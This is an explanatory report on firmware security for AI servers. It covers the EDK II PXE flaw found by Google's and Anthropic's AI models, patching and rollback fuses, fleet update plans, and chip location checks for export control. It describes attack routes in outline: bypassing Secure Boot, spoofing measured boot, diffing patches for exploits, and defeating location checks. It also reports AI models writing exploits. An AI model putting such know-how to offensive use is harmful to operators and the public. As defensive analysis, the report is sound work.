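The owner of an AI server usually has only the firmware binary. A decompiler can turn it into rough C, but without the programmers' comments and most of their names. Reverse engineering is slow, but it lets an auditor examine the code that the machine actually runs without the manufacturer's cooperation. NVIDIA's attack team reverse-engineered AMI's management controller firmware. The method fails if nobody can obtain a readable image because the manufacturer encrypts it or the code is in a boot ROM.

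Component lists, known as software bills of materials (SBOMs), have a narrower use because they only help find flaws that somebody has already discovered. When researchers announce a flaw in a common library, an operator can search the list for affected machines instead of waiting for each supplier to reply. The list can miss code that a programmer copied in without recording it, and it can raise false alarms when a supplier has fixed an old library without changing its version number.

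### Checking that the binary matches its source

A clean source review doesn't show that the shipped software is safe if the manufacturer built it from different code. In 2020, investigators found that attackers had broken into the build system of SolarWinds, a US company that makes network management software. The attackers' malware replaced one source file during compilation and restored the original afterwards. SolarWinds signed the result, and up to 18,000 customers installed it.

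A reproducible build would have exposed the swap. Two people compile the same source with the same tools on separate computers and compare hashes. Normally the hashes differ because compilers add dates and folder names or process files in a different order, so the developers first have to remove these variations. They also leave the manufacturer's signature out of the comparison. If the hashes still differ, either the build isn't fully reproducible or someone has altered one of the copies.

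Builders also have to start from the right source. In the XZ Utils case of 2024, part of the back door was in the published source package but not in the public code repository. Anyone who rebuilt the package would have reproduced the back door exactly. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, pointed out in 1984 that even when the source is clean, a malicious compiler can add a back door to every program it compiles. If both builders use that compiler, they will get the same bad result. The usual defence is to build with a second, unrelated compiler.

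Coreboot, an open-source alternative to most UEFI firmware, has supported reproducible builds for years. Outsiders can't use the method on NVIDIA's closed GPU firmware.

### Outside review under S.A.F.E.

The Open Compute Project (OCP), through which cloud companies share hardware designs, launched the Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement (S.A.F.E.) in 2023 as a partial answer to this secrecy. Large cloud companies had been auditing the same drives and network cards separately, and smaller buyers mostly couldn't get an audit at all.

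Under the programme, a manufacturer hires an OCP-approved security firm and gives it the source code in confidence. The firm reports its findings, and the manufacturer fixes what it can. The firm then publishes a short signed report with the firmware's version and hash, the scope of the review and any unfixed flaws. A customer can compare that hash with the one in a device's attestation report, which links the review to the code on a particular machine.

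The manufacturer chooses and pays the reviewer, which is a conflict of interest, though OCP limits this by approving the firms. The full findings stay private, so readers can't tell from a clean short report how thorough the review was. Each report also applies to only one version. NVIDIA's list for the DGX B300 has 21 entries, and if each one changed four times a year, the server would need 84 reports a year. Buyers should ask whether the reviewer compiled the firmware from the source it examined, because otherwise the published hash might belong to a different program.

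### An 18-year-old flaw in EDK II

CVE-2026-97631 is a flaw in EDK II, the code behind most servers' UEFI firmware. It went unnoticed even though the code is open source and had been reviewed repeatedly. The TianoCore project maintains EDK II, and AMI, Insyde and Phoenix, which supply UEFI firmware to computer makers, all use it extensively.

The flaw is in the driver that starts a machine over the network using the PXE standard. Data centres use network boot to install and repair servers, and many servers try it first whenever they power on, according to MadRobot's *An unreleased Anthropic AI found an 18-year-old hole in the firmware* (2026). The driver stores incoming error messages in a fixed-size block of memory. If a message is too long, the driver miscalculates how much to copy and overwrites the memory next to the block. An attacker can use this to crash the machine or, with more work,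 to run their own code.

Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's AI Found an 18-Year-Old Critical Flaw Hiding in Server Firmware*, reports that maintainers had revised the code four times, security auditors had reviewed it and fuzzing projects had targeted it, but none of them had found the error.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2008 | A developer adds the faulty length calculation |
| November 2010 | The same error enters the code for IPv6, the newer internet protocol |
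| Mid-2023 | The network package no longer has a designated maintainer |
| February 2026 | TianoCore ranks it as its most urgent unmaintained package |
| May 2026 | Google's AI pipeline finds the flaw |
| Early September 2026 | Anthropic's unreleased model finds it too |
| September 2026 | AMI publishes a description and a proposed fix |
| 15 October 2026 | TianoCore merges the fix |
| 22 October 2026 | TianoCore publishes its advisory, rating the flaw 9.5 out of 10 |
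| 26 October 2026 | Microsoft fixes Project Mu, its own version of EDK II |
| 11–13 November 2026 | Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) builds its first corrected server firmware |

Most of these dates come from The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026), which also describes how the two searches worked. Google's firmware security team used a pipeline built on its Gemini models. Before an engineer looks at the results, the pipeline cross-checks possible bugs, removes duplicates and tests whether an attacker could reach the faulty code. Anthropic's model worked from the source code alone, without a crash to show where the flaw might be. It also wrote a fix, tests, versions of the fix for older releases and rules for detecting attacks, which Anthropic's researchers checked.

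Google then showed in its laboratory that the flaw defeats UEFI Secure Boot. The team's attack code repaired the damaged memory to keep the machine running, then changed the signature checks in the running firmware. Dan Holmes-Mitra of Google wrote that "the firmware booted an unsigned OS image without complaint", with Secure Boot still on.

An attack like this could presumably also fool measured boot. The machine hashes its UEFI firmware before the attack, so the firmware's measurement is genuine. The attacker's code could then start a different bootloader and operating system but record the hashes of the expected ones.

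The finders had planned to keep the flaw secret until January 2027, about eight months after Google found it, but AMI's proposed fix was public in September. Slashdot's *Code-Execution Flaw In UEFI Firmware Threatens Most Servers On Planet Earth* (2026) quotes Dan Goodin's warning that skilled hackers could easily work out an attack from the patch. Hackers had at least six weeks to do so before HPE's first corrected build.

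The attack has limits. Faisal notes that an attacker must be on the local network during the seconds or minutes when a machine is booting over it. Red Hat says that servers booting from a local disk are not exposed through this route. The attacker's code runs only once, although it can install something more permanent. To run code rather than just cause a crash, the attacker must know which firmware build the target uses. Harper (2026), in *Critical UEFI Flaw Exposes Millions Of Servers To Hijacking Threat*, treats this as requiring some insider knowledge.

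These limits are weaker in an AI data centre. Its servers are often identical, and manufacturers usually let anyone download their firmware, so an attacker could develop an attack for one build and use it thousands of times. The short boot window also gives little protection, because if 1,000 servers each restart once a month and try to boot from the network first, one of them boots about every 44 minutes.

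### PixieFail, in the same package

Researchers had already found serious bugs in EDK II's network package. In January 2024, the French security company Quarkslab published nine flaws there under the name PixieFail, after what it called a "cursory inspection". SecurityWeek lists Microsoft, Arm, Insyde, Phoenix and AMI among the companies using the affected code.

Several PixieFail flaws resemble the one from 2008, because the code used a length supplied by the sender without checking it or copied a fixed amount of data into a space that could be smaller. Two others sent the firmware into an endless loop, so the machine never finished starting. Another made the numbers that identify TCP connections predictable, a weakness network engineers had known about since 1985. The worst of the nine could let an attacker run code without a password.

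Quarkslab examined the IPv6 code, which had contained a copy of the 2008 error since 2010, but didn't report the error. A quick inspection can't be faulted for missing it, but finding nine flaws so easily strongly suggested there were more. The package had already lost its maintainer by then, and more than two years passed before Google's pipeline found the older flaw. An auditor should therefore ask who maintains each component as well as what earlier reviews found, and should treat ten fixed bugs in a component with no maintainer as a reason to examine it again.

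### What AI changes

AI was helping to find firmware flaws by 2025, but people had to do much of the work. In March 2025, Microsoft reported 20 flaws in the open-source bootloaders GRUB2, U-Boot and Barebox, which its researchers had found with help from the company's Security Copilot. When they asked it for the five most pressing problems in part of GRUB2, three of its answers were false alarms, one was not exploitable and one was a real vulnerability.

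Progress since then has been fast. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, used Claude Opus 4.6 to find bugs in the Linux kernel, including one that was 23 years old. According to InfoQ (2026), he also tried Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5, which had come out eight and six months earlier, and they found only a small fraction of the same bugs. The kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman described a sudden change in the quality of AI-written bug reports: "Now we have real reports." Anthropic later reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

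Claude has also found flaws in firmware code. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-50T0MN89 · uboot* describes one in U-Boot, a bootloader that many management controllers use. The crash log shows the program trying to run code at what looks like a marker address, which suggests that an attacker could redirect it. Anthropic's security team triaged the finding. Human checking has become the bottleneck. Carlini had hundreds of possible kernel bugs that he couldn't report because he hadn't confirmed them. Google's pipeline is partly an attempt to automate this checking.

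These models also miss flaws, so a clean result from one doesn't prove that the code has none. Eclypsium discusses a Linux kernel flaw called Bad Epoll that Mythos failed to find. A model's written reasoning can still point a human researcher to suspicious behaviour.

Two separate audits can give a rough estimate of how many bugs both missed. If one finds 20 bugs, the other finds 15 and 10 appear on both lists, the second audit has found half of the first one's bugs. Assuming it also found half of all the bugs, the total is about 30, and the two audits together have found 25, leaving about 5. The real total is probably higher, because both audits tend to find the easy bugs.

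The biggest change for owners of AI servers may be in analyzing binaries. The laptop firmware that would take a person 20 years to read is roughly 85 million tokens (the word fragments that language models process), assuming 12 per line. At $5 per million tokens, one reading would cost about $425. A proper audit would need many passes and testing, but even a hundred passes would cost less than an engineer's yearly salary. The runZero team's AI-assisted search of management controller firmware has shown that work on this scale is practical.

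Deliberate back doors are harder to find than mistakes. In early 2026, the software company Quesma hid back doors in programs of up to about 40 MB and gave AI models a decompiler and other analysis tools. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, found about half, and models also reported back doors in clean programs. Newer models would probably do better, but these back doors were fairly simple, and an expert insider could test a new back door against the same models before adding it.

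### Whether defenders or attackers gain more

Manufacturers can audit their firmware before selling it, which gives defenders one clear advantage. This matters most for boot ROMs, because their bugs are permanent. A fix in shared code like EDK II can also help nearly every server maker, and AI can now both find the bug and write the fix. Old code contains a limited number of bugs, so repeated audits should eventually make undiscovered ones rarer.

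Attackers can use the same kind of model, and they need only one bug that works. Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) describes five complete attacks that an unreleased model built, including one that took over Linux remotely without any action by the user. According to Faisal, Anthropic treats Google's discovery of the same EDK II flaw as a warning that others with similar tools could have found it. The flaw had gone unnoticed for 18 years before it was found twice, weeks apart according to Faisal, or about four months apart by The Hacker News' dates.

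Fixes also reach machines slowly, even virtual machines, whose UEFI firmware is easier to update because it is an ordinary software package. The first two rows of the table cover such packages.

| Flaw | Interval | Time |
|---|---|---|
| PixieFail | Public disclosure to AlmaLinux's *alsa-2024:2264* (2024), which fixed several of the flaws | 105 days |
| CVE-2025-2296, a way around Secure Boot in EDK II | GCVE's *Un-verified kernel bypass Secure Boot mechanism in direct boot mode* (2025) to Red Hat's *RHSA-2026:18465* (2026), whose description matches | 161 days |
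| CVE-2026-97631 | Google's discovery to the fix in EDK II | About five months |
| CVE-2026-97631 | Advisory to HPE's first corrected build | 20 days |
| CVE-2026-97631 | Fix to deployed servers, as Anthropic estimates | 6 to 12 months or more |

Attackers can work much faster than this. Comparing firmware from before and after a patch shows which code changed, and so roughly where the bug was. According to a June 2026 Security Boulevard headline, Mythos can produce exploits for patched flaws in minutes or hours. For CVE-2026-97631, ThreatRoundup's *Google and Anthropic AI Both Found the 18-Year-Old UEFI Boot Bug* (2026) noted reports of exploit code in three public repositories within 41 days of the advisory. It also warned that such code is often fake, and said that nobody had reported a real attack.

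Patch delays add more to a server's exposure than faster exploits do. Suppose that a patch takes 270 days to reach a server. If attackers need 30 days to build an exploit, the server is exposed for 240 days. If they need only one day, it is exposed for 269 days, about 12% longer. Cutting the patch time to 30 days would reduce that exposure to 29 days, a drop of nearly 90%.

On this evidence, AI helps attackers more than defenders on servers already in use, at least for the next few years. New products should benefit from better audits. The balance will differ between operators, because a large cloud company that builds its own firmware can audit and fix it directly, while the owner of an older server has to wait for the manufacturer. ThreatRoundup reports that Supermicro offers the fix for many older boards only "by request".

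Keeping flaws secret for long is also becoming harder to justify. It gives suppliers time to prepare, but a flaw in EDK II involves so many companies that one can easily publish too early, as AMI did. TianoCore's maintainers now argue that secrecy achieves little when someone else's AI can rediscover the flaw with little effort. That argument is strongest when operators can protect themselves without a patch. For CVE-2026-97631, they can turn off network boot on machines that start from a local disk, keep the installation network separate, and filter out oversized error messages there. Blocking every message of that type would disrupt normal traffic.

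## Updating, preventing rollback and recovering

A fix for a firmware flaw protects a server only once somebody installs it, and the mechanism that installs it can also bring back an old bug or leave a machine that won't start. The main US guidance on this is the guideline that Regenscheid drafted, NIST Special Publication 800-193. It sets out three duties:

- **Protect:** firmware and important settings can change only through an approved process.
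- **Detect:** the device can tell when something has corrupted them.
- **Recover:** the device can return to a sound version.

Regenscheid expects protection to fail sometimes, so the draft also covers detection and recovery. It calls a machine "resilient" only if every device the machine needs to start and work meets the requirements for all three. A server with excellent UEFI firmware can still be useless if an attacker wipes the firmware in its power supplies. A simple device that can't check or restore its own firmware may rely on a more capable device nearby, provided that device meets the same requirements.

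### One update from package to fallback

Suppose a device has two banks of flash memory, A and B. It runs version 5 from bank A, and the manufacturer releases version 6.

1. The manufacturer supplies a package with the image, its version number and a signature. The signature makes the update authentic, but the owner still has to authorise it.
2. The device checks the signature, either in working memory before writing anything or in the spare bank before that bank becomes active.
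3. The device stages version 6 in bank B and leaves bank A alone. A power cut at this point damages only the spare copy.
4. At the next reset, the device starts from bank B. The boot ROM checks the signature again, because somebody could have changed the flash chip since step 2.
5. If version 6 starts properly, it confirms this by setting a marker. A watchdog timer restarts the device if the new firmware hangs before it gets that far.
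6. If no confirmation arrives after a few attempts, the device falls back to version 5 in bank A.

The signature check protects the device, the second check and the watchdog detect a problem, and bank A provides the recovery.

After an update, the device still holds settings that the old firmware wrote, so Regenscheid wants the new firmware to work with them, convert them or reset them to defaults. If the device later falls back to the old firmware, that firmware may not be able to read the current settings, so the device should save a copy of the old ones before switching to the new firmware.

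### Updating a DGX B300

NVIDIA's *Firmware Update Steps* for the DGX B300 begins with draining the server, which means moving or stopping all its jobs. A heavy workload during an update can leave a component unusable. Diagnostics and monitoring have to stop too, since even NVIDIA's status command, nvidia-smi, can prevent the VBIOS update.

The operator compares the installed versions with those in the new package and updates the main management controller first, presumably because it installs the rest. After restarting the controller, the operator updates the motherboard tray, then the GPU tray, and cuts the mains power. Finally, the operator checks the versions, copies the new controller and UEFI firmware to their second flash partitions, and updates the drives.

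New firmware doesn't take effect until the right kind of reset, according to NVIDIA. The times below are NVIDIA's for the August 2026 release.

| Part | Update time | What activates it |
|---|---|---|
| Main management controller | 24 minutes | Restarting the controller |
| UEFI firmware | 9 minutes | Restarting the server |
| Four sets of programmable logic chips | 74 minutes | Cutting the mains power |
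| Signature-checking chips on the motherboard tray | 1 minute | Cutting the mains power |
| GPU tray, all parts at once | 11 minutes | Restarting the server, or cutting the mains power for some parts |

Done one after another, these updates take about two hours, most of it for the programmable logic chips. Updating the motherboard tray's parts in parallel cuts the total to about 45 minutes, plus the restarts. If an operator restarts the server without cutting the mains power, the circuits will still run the old logic even though the new files are on the flash chips.

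The power-cycle command in the B300 procedure also resets the management controller's configuration, including the login, which becomes "admin" with the password "admin". An operator who automates the update should set a new password immediately and check that IPMI is still off. If the password step fails on 0.5% of 10,000 servers, 50 controllers will have a login that anybody can look up.

Servers that have missed several updates can need an extra step. NVIDIA's *Firmware Update Steps* for the DGX B200 warns that old and new VBIOS versions store data in incompatible ways, so a direct update may fail and the operator has to install an intermediate version first. The operator also has to unplug all the power supplies for five to six minutes. For its GB200 racks, NVIDIA recommends a dry run on the switch trays to confirm which versions the update would install.

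### A counter that only goes up

Rollback protection stops an attacker from reinstalling an old signed version with a known bug. The manufacturer gives each image a security version number, and the device rejects any image whose number is below a minimum recorded in fuses.

A fuse can change from 0 to 1 but not back, so a rollback counter made of fuses can't use ordinary binary numbers. Going from 3 (011) to 4 (100) would mean restoring two burned fuses. Instead, the device burns one more fuse for each step, and the number of burned fuses is the minimum firmware version it will accept. A 64-bit counter allows 64 steps. A manufacturer that used one for every monthly release would run out after five years and four months. If it used only two a year, for serious security fixes, they would last 32 years.

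Counter sizes vary. Microchip describes a 255-bit counter, while the CHIPS Alliance, the industry group that hosts Caliptra, allots 128 bits to the main firmware's counter in the Caliptra fuse map. The group recommends three fuses for each bit and treats the bit as burned if any of the three reads as burned, because a fuse is much more likely to get stuck at 0 than to change to 1 on its own.

In an example from the CHIPS Alliance's *Security Version Number (SVN) Anti-Rollback Specification*, a device runs version 10 and has a minimum of 7. It would treat other images like this:

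| Image offered | Signature | At or above the minimum? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 11 | Valid | Yes | Accepted |
| Version 8 | Valid | Yes | Accepted, so the owner can go back if version 10 is faulty |
| Version 6 | Valid | No | Refused |
| Version 12, altered by an attacker | Invalid | Yes | Refused |

The device makes this comparison during the update and again at start-up. An attacker who writes version 6 directly to the flash chip avoids the first comparison but not the second. The device will then start only if its other bank holds an acceptable image.

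Raising the minimum can also remove the device's own fallback. If bank A still holds version 6 when the minimum rises to 7, the device can no longer fall back to that bank. The safe order is to test the new version, copy it to both banks and only then burn the fuse. Similarly, Silicon Labs' *Firmware Fallback with Anti-Rollback* describes burning the new minimum after the owner has verified that the firmware works.

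In Caliptra's design, only the boot ROM burns these fuses, following instructions in signed images, and it does so before any updatable firmware runs. If updatable firmware could burn them, an attacker who compromised it could burn the whole counter and make the device reject every version the manufacturer had released. A power cut during the burn is harmless because a partial burn can't lower the count, and the ROM finishes the burn at the next start.

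### Why manufacturers hesitate to burn a fuse

A faulty release is hard to reverse once the manufacturer has raised the minimum permitted firmware version. NVIDIA's *DGX B200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.03.1* lists a fix for a VBIOS bug that made Blackwell GPUs hang after more than 60 days of uptime. A two-week test could not have caught that bug. If a manufacturer raised the minimum after such a test, customers would first see the hangs more than six weeks later, when they could no longer reinstall the earlier version.

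The manufacturer could still recover the devices by signing another release with a high enough version number. That release could be the old code with a new number, but this would bring back the old security hole. Customers can't sign a release themselves, so they have to wait for the manufacturer to do it.

Official advice on firmware downgrades is mixed. PSA Certified's *Implementing the 10 Security Goals* notes that a European standard for consumer devices calls for blocking them, while NIST guidance says that some organisations may want to return to an earlier version if an update breaks something. Regenscheid's compromise, letting someone at the machine approve a downgrade, is sensible for one server but unworkable for 10,000.

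The version number and the minimum can instead change separately, as in the Caliptra example. Until the minimum rises, however, an attacker can reinstall the vulnerable version. An operator can guard against this in the meantime by requiring the new version or later in its attestation policy.

NVIDIA calls its version of the mechanism "ratcheting" in *Rollback Protection*, which covers its small Jetson computers. For its own bootloader components, NVIDIA adds together two counters, one burned at its factory and one that the device maker can raise later. Two chips of the same model, bought a year apart, could therefore refuse different versions. Intel also uses security version numbers on its Gaudi AI accelerators. According to NVIDIA, the management controller on its switches has a command that shows the minimum version, so buyers can ask for the same information about every part of a server.

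### Patching 10,000 servers

An operator with 10,000 servers that updates 200 a day needs 50 days to update them all. The average server waits 25 days, so the fleet accumulates 250,000 server-days of exposure. If 500 servers hold the most valuable weights, the operator can update those first and finish them in two and a half days.

The table compares four plans, with days counted from when the operator has a signed fix. In the staged plan, the operator updates 10 servers immediately, 100 more on day 3, and 200 a day from day 7. In the emergency plan, the operator stops all jobs and updates 5,000 servers a day. The last column assumes the new firmware has a fault that takes a week to appear.

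| Plan | Last server protected | Average exposure | Servers with faulty firmware after a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady, 200 a day | Day 50 | 25 days | 1,400 |
| Staged | Day 57 | 32 days | 110 |
| Emergency | Day 2 | 1 day | 10,000 |
| Switch off the affected feature within a day, then staged | Day 1 | Half a day | 110 |

Switching off the affected feature is the best plan where possible. It suits a flaw like CVE-2026-97631, since many servers don't need network boot, but nobody can switch off the code that sets up memory. The operator also has to check that the feature stays off, because an update may restore the default settings.

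When no feature can be switched off, the choice depends on whether attackers are already using the flaw. If they are, the emergency plan is worth its risks, preferably after a few hours of testing on ten servers. If they aren't, the staged plan is worth the extra week because it lowers the risk of a bad update. The B200 bug would not have been found in time under any of the plans, because even the staged plan finishes before day 60.

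At 45 minutes a server, updating the whole fleet would use about 60,000 GPU-hours, or $180,000 at $3 each. Updating the parts one after another would raise the cost to about $480,000. Draining the servers is often a harder problem than the lost computing time, because a training job may use thousands of servers and stop when any one of them restarts. Updating 200 random servers a day could interrupt the same job repeatedly for weeks. It makes more sense to update all of a job's servers together, just after the job has saved its progress.

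### Why fixes arrive late

These plans start when the operator receives the fix, which may be months after it was written. If the fix takes 180 days to arrive, average exposure is 205 days under the steady plan and 181 days under the emergency one. Stopping the whole fleet would therefore reduce average exposure by only 12%.

A fix for UEFI firmware often passes through four organisations. The upstream project or chip maker corrects the original code. A firmware supplier such as AMI merges the correction into its own version, which may be years older or heavily modified. The server maker adapts that version to each board, tests it and signs it. The operator then tests it again with its own software and settings. Keeping the flaw secret before disclosure lets these organisations do some of this work in parallel, but the server maker can't finish testing until it receives the supplier's code.

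Supermicro's *AMD Security Bulletin AMD-SB-3023, February 2026* (2026) shows that one set of flaws can require firmware updates for many boards. It covers 19 flaws in AMD server platforms, some of them affecting SEV-SNP, and lists the corrected firmware version separately for 39 boards or groups of boards. According to the bulletin, Supermicro had created the new firmware but was still testing it. Four of the flaws have identifiers from 2024, so somebody had reserved them at least 13 months earlier.

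GPU firmware can also reach the operator through the server maker instead of directly from NVIDIA. Dell's *PowerEdge* support article directs owners of NVIDIA H100s to Dell's website for the firmware. This lets Dell test the GPU firmware with the rest of the machine, but a fix on NVIDIA's website may not yet be available for a Dell server.

Manufacturers also bundle fixes. Eclypsium's August 2026 podcast *BTS #80* discusses how an organisation may have to install a broad upgrade to fix a handful of flaws, and then deal with changed settings and compatibility problems. Vlad Babkin of Eclypsium argues that AI is speeding up the discovery of bugs more than their repair. If so, the backlog of fixes will grow at all these companies. A large buyer can limit the delay by contract, for instance to 30 days between an upstream fix and a signed image for the buyer's exact model.

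### The update channel as a way in

An attacker who controls the update process doesn't need another route into the firmware. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-22097* (2026), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes an update mechanism with no signature check, which let anyone who could reach it upload any file and run code. The vulnerability has a severity score of 9.3 out of 10.

The code that checks a signature can itself be vulnerable. stack.watch's *Firmware Upgrade File Verification Command Injection (CVE-2026-43830)* (2026) describes a bug in upgrade file verification that let an attacker on the network run commands without logging in. Verification code has to read a file before confirming that it is genuine, so the code should read as little as possible and run with few privileges.

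The servers that distribute updates need less trust, because each device checks the signature itself. An intruder on those servers can't forge an image but can send an old one or withhold the new one. The fuse counter may block the old image. To notice a withheld update, the operator has to compare the fleet's firmware versions with the manufacturer's list, obtained through a separate channel.

A stolen signing key is especially serious. Regenscheid points out that if a device stores its list of accepted keys in rewritable memory, the manufacturer can replace a stolen key, but attackers can also try to tamper with the list. Requiring several approvals for each update reduces the damage from any one theft. Petrie and Aarne propose security hardware for accelerators that accepts an update only if enough parties in a fixed group have authorised it. An operator can already do something similar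 by requiring two administrators to approve each firmware package, but this doesn't stop an attacker who bypasses the operator's update system.

### Firmware that nobody can update

No update can change a boot ROM or burned fuses, so a flaw like the one in NVIDIA's Tegra X1 lasts as long as the chips do.

Some new AI chips make part of the model permanent as well. The start-up Taalas designs its chips around a particular model. It told The Next Platform (2026) that it hard-codes the weights in mask ROM and pairs this with rewritable memory. Its HC1 chip can run only Llama 3.1 8B, a model from 2024, according to heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon*. Customers can still adjust the length of text it handles and fine-tune it with small sets of extra weights called LoRA adapters.

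Malicious firmware can't rewrite weights that are built into the chip's circuit, though it could presumably still load a malicious adapter or alter the output. But the owner can't replace those weights either without buying a new chip. If somebody finds a dangerous behaviour in the model, the owner can try to suppress it with an adapter or a filter, but the weights stay the same.

Firmware on a flash chip is fixed in practice once the manufacturer stops supporting it. Supermicro's February bulletin still covered boards for the EPYC 7001, which AMD launched in 2017, but buyers can't count on nine years of support. Secure boot can also prevent others from taking over the updates, because a device that accepts only firmware signed with the manufacturer's key will reject a fix written by the owner or a volunteer. Buyers should ask whether security updates will last as long as they plan to run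 the server, and whether they can install their own key when updates end.

The owner of a device with an unfixable flaw has three options:

- **Replace it.** This is the only complete remedy, and it's slow across a whole industry. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that an old generation of accelerators stays useful for frontier AI development for 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor comes out.
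- **Isolate it.** The owner can block the ports or networks that an attacker would need, and move the machine to work with public models and data.
- **Accept the risk.** This is reasonable for a flaw that requires physical access if the machine is in a well-guarded building. The owner should record the reason and a date for reviewing it, because a resale or a move to another data centre would change the answer.

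### When the recovery image is suspect

A spare copy of the firmware helps only if the attacker couldn't change it too. Regenscheid therefore wants the recovery image and the code that restores it to be protected independently of the running firmware. On many devices, the running firmware can write to both of the banks that store firmware images, so an attacker who controls it can damage both. The device's usual copying step can also copy a bad image to the second bank, even if the attacker never writes to that bank.

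A recovery image can also be genuine but too old. If it contains the bug that the attacker used, restoring it starts what Regenscheid calls an "attack/recovery cycle", in which the attacker breaks in again and the device restores the same vulnerable version. Attackers can also target the settings that control recovery, so a device shouldn't rely on its stored policy to repair its settings.

An operator who doubts both banks can rebuild the device from outside:

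1. Disconnect the server from every network, then copy both banks and rewrite them with a current image, using an external programmer as for a newly delivered server.
2. Reset the settings to factory defaults instead of restoring a backup that the attacker may have altered.
3. Close the original way in, by turning off the affected feature if there is no fix yet.
4. Reconnect the server to an isolated network and attest it before giving it any keys or weights.

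If the device still fails attestation, or nobody can read its memory, the operator should replace the part.

This procedure doesn't scale well. Suppose an attacker corrupts the firmware on 10,000 servers and each one takes a technician half an hour to restore. Twenty technicians working eight-hour days could restore 320 a day and would finish in about a month. Devices that can restore themselves from a protected image could be running again the same day. Buyers should therefore ask the supplier to erase both banks of a test server and then recover it without opening the case.

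## When governments or rivals must rely on the firmware

The earlier sections assumed that a server's owner wants its firmware to be sound, but the owner of an exported accelerator may want to defeat its firmware. A government that puts a rule into the firmware of a GPU abroad relies on code in a machine that somebody else powers, connects to a network and can open. The buyer, in turn, has to trust code from a company that must obey a foreign government.

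Lawmakers and researchers have proposed three main ways to build such rules into accelerators.

| Proposal | Firmware that would carry it | Signal it needs | What an owner with the hardware could try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location check | The GPU's attestation firmware, helped by ordinary software on the server | A timed exchange with a server at a known place | Extract the signing key, or disconnect the chip |
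| Licence or usage limit | The GPU's start-up and security firmware | A signed permit, and a clock or counter that the owner can't reset | Keep the firmware from before the rule, disturb the check, or restore an old counter |
| Flexible hardware-enabled guarantee | Open code on a separate processor beside the accelerator | Data about the accelerator's work, and the time | Disconnect the processor, feed it false data, or open its enclosure |

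### Checking where a chip is

US rules bar the sale of NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs to China, but some get there anyway. FDD Action (2026), a US advocacy group that supports chip tracking, cites a Reuters report that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its latest model on smuggled Blackwells. In *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, Mollman (2026) reports that Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, told a Senate committee in December 2026 that he believed smuggling was happening.

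A data-centre GPU has no satellite receiver, and its owner could fool one with false signals. The main technical proposal instead measures how long the chip takes to answer a question:

1. A landmark server, in a known and guarded place, sends the chip a fresh random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a key that only it holds and returns the signature.
3. The landmark stops the clock when the reply arrives, then checks the signature.

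Light in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond. The signal has to reach the GPU and come back, so each millisecond of total delay allows for at most 100 km of distance. If a landmark in Singapore receives a valid reply after 8 milliseconds, the GPU must be within 800 km, which is consistent with a data centre in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km away. A reply from the Chinese island of Hainan, about 2,000 km away, would take at least 20 milliseconds.

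An owner can add delay but can't remove it, so a chip in Shenzhen can't pass for one in Singapore. A fast reply is therefore good evidence of where a chip is. A slow reply is only a reason to investigate, because a chip in Singapore with a poor connection can look as if it were in Shenzhen.

An owner could exceed the distance limit in two ways. Radio signals travel through air at about 300 km per millisecond, so a chain of microwave links could extend the limit from 800 km to 1,200 km. If the landmark deducts 5 milliseconds for signing and the owner finds a way to sign in 1, that adds another 400 km. A cautious operator would set the landmark to deduct nothing and assume the higher speed.

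Both problems matter near a border, though not much in Singapore. Hanoi is roughly 150 km from China, so a landmark there would need a reply within 1.5 milliseconds, and a small security processor may take longer than that just to sign. Cryptographers get round this by having the chip answer quickly with a value calculated from a secret, then sign the whole exchange afterwards.

The H100 already signs a random number as part of attestation, so a basic check may need no new firmware. Developers have demonstrated delay-based checks on H100s, according to *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026), a commentary for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative US think tank.

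The timing proves only that something holding the key is nearby. If an owner extracts the key from a smuggled GPU, a cheap computer in Singapore can respond in its place. TEE.fail extracted such keys from server processors, though nobody has publicly done this to a data-centre GPU. Each GPU has its own key, so a smuggler with 5,000 GPUs would need to extract 5,000 keys. At an hour each, that would take about 208 days of nonstop work on one bench, or three weeks on ten. A firmware bug that let software read the keys would cut the total to an afternoon. The key also has to be inside the GPU, because an owner could leave a separate module in Singapore and ship the rest.

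An owner can also disconnect the chip. A GPU that stops responding might be in a smuggler's warehouse, a repair shop or an air-gapped data centre, so somebody has to go and look. The location check can't detect a Chinese company renting GPUs in Malaysia over the internet, because those chips are where they should be.

### The Chip Security Act and NVIDIA's own software

The US Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require exporters to guard against chip smuggling, though its requirements have loosened since. According to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*, the original Senate bill would have given exporters 180 days to add location verification to advanced chips and required them to report any chip that was diverted or tampered with to the Commerce Department.

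The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (July 2025) let exporters use periodic audits, certificates from a US company that controls the chips, or pings to a landmark server through "secure software or firmware". The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 allowed a year. Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) points out that inspections are only one of about four options in the bill, and that "periodic" doesn't mean unannounced, so an owner could move chips before the inspectors arrive. Rehman disclaims legal expertise, but the point is sound. A June 2026 amendment from the bill's House sponsor, Huizenga (2026), began with an assessment of which mechanisms might work.

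On 8 December 2026, congressional negotiators released the text of the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that the bill includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips, and that the House could vote that week. *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) lists the Chip Security Act among three chip bills in the package. The package would also ban exports of Blackwell chips to China for 18 months and require licences for remote access to AI chips, which would address the rental problem. If the final law keeps the range of options in the earlier versions, the Commerce Department could enforce it through inspections and paperwork, without any new firmware.

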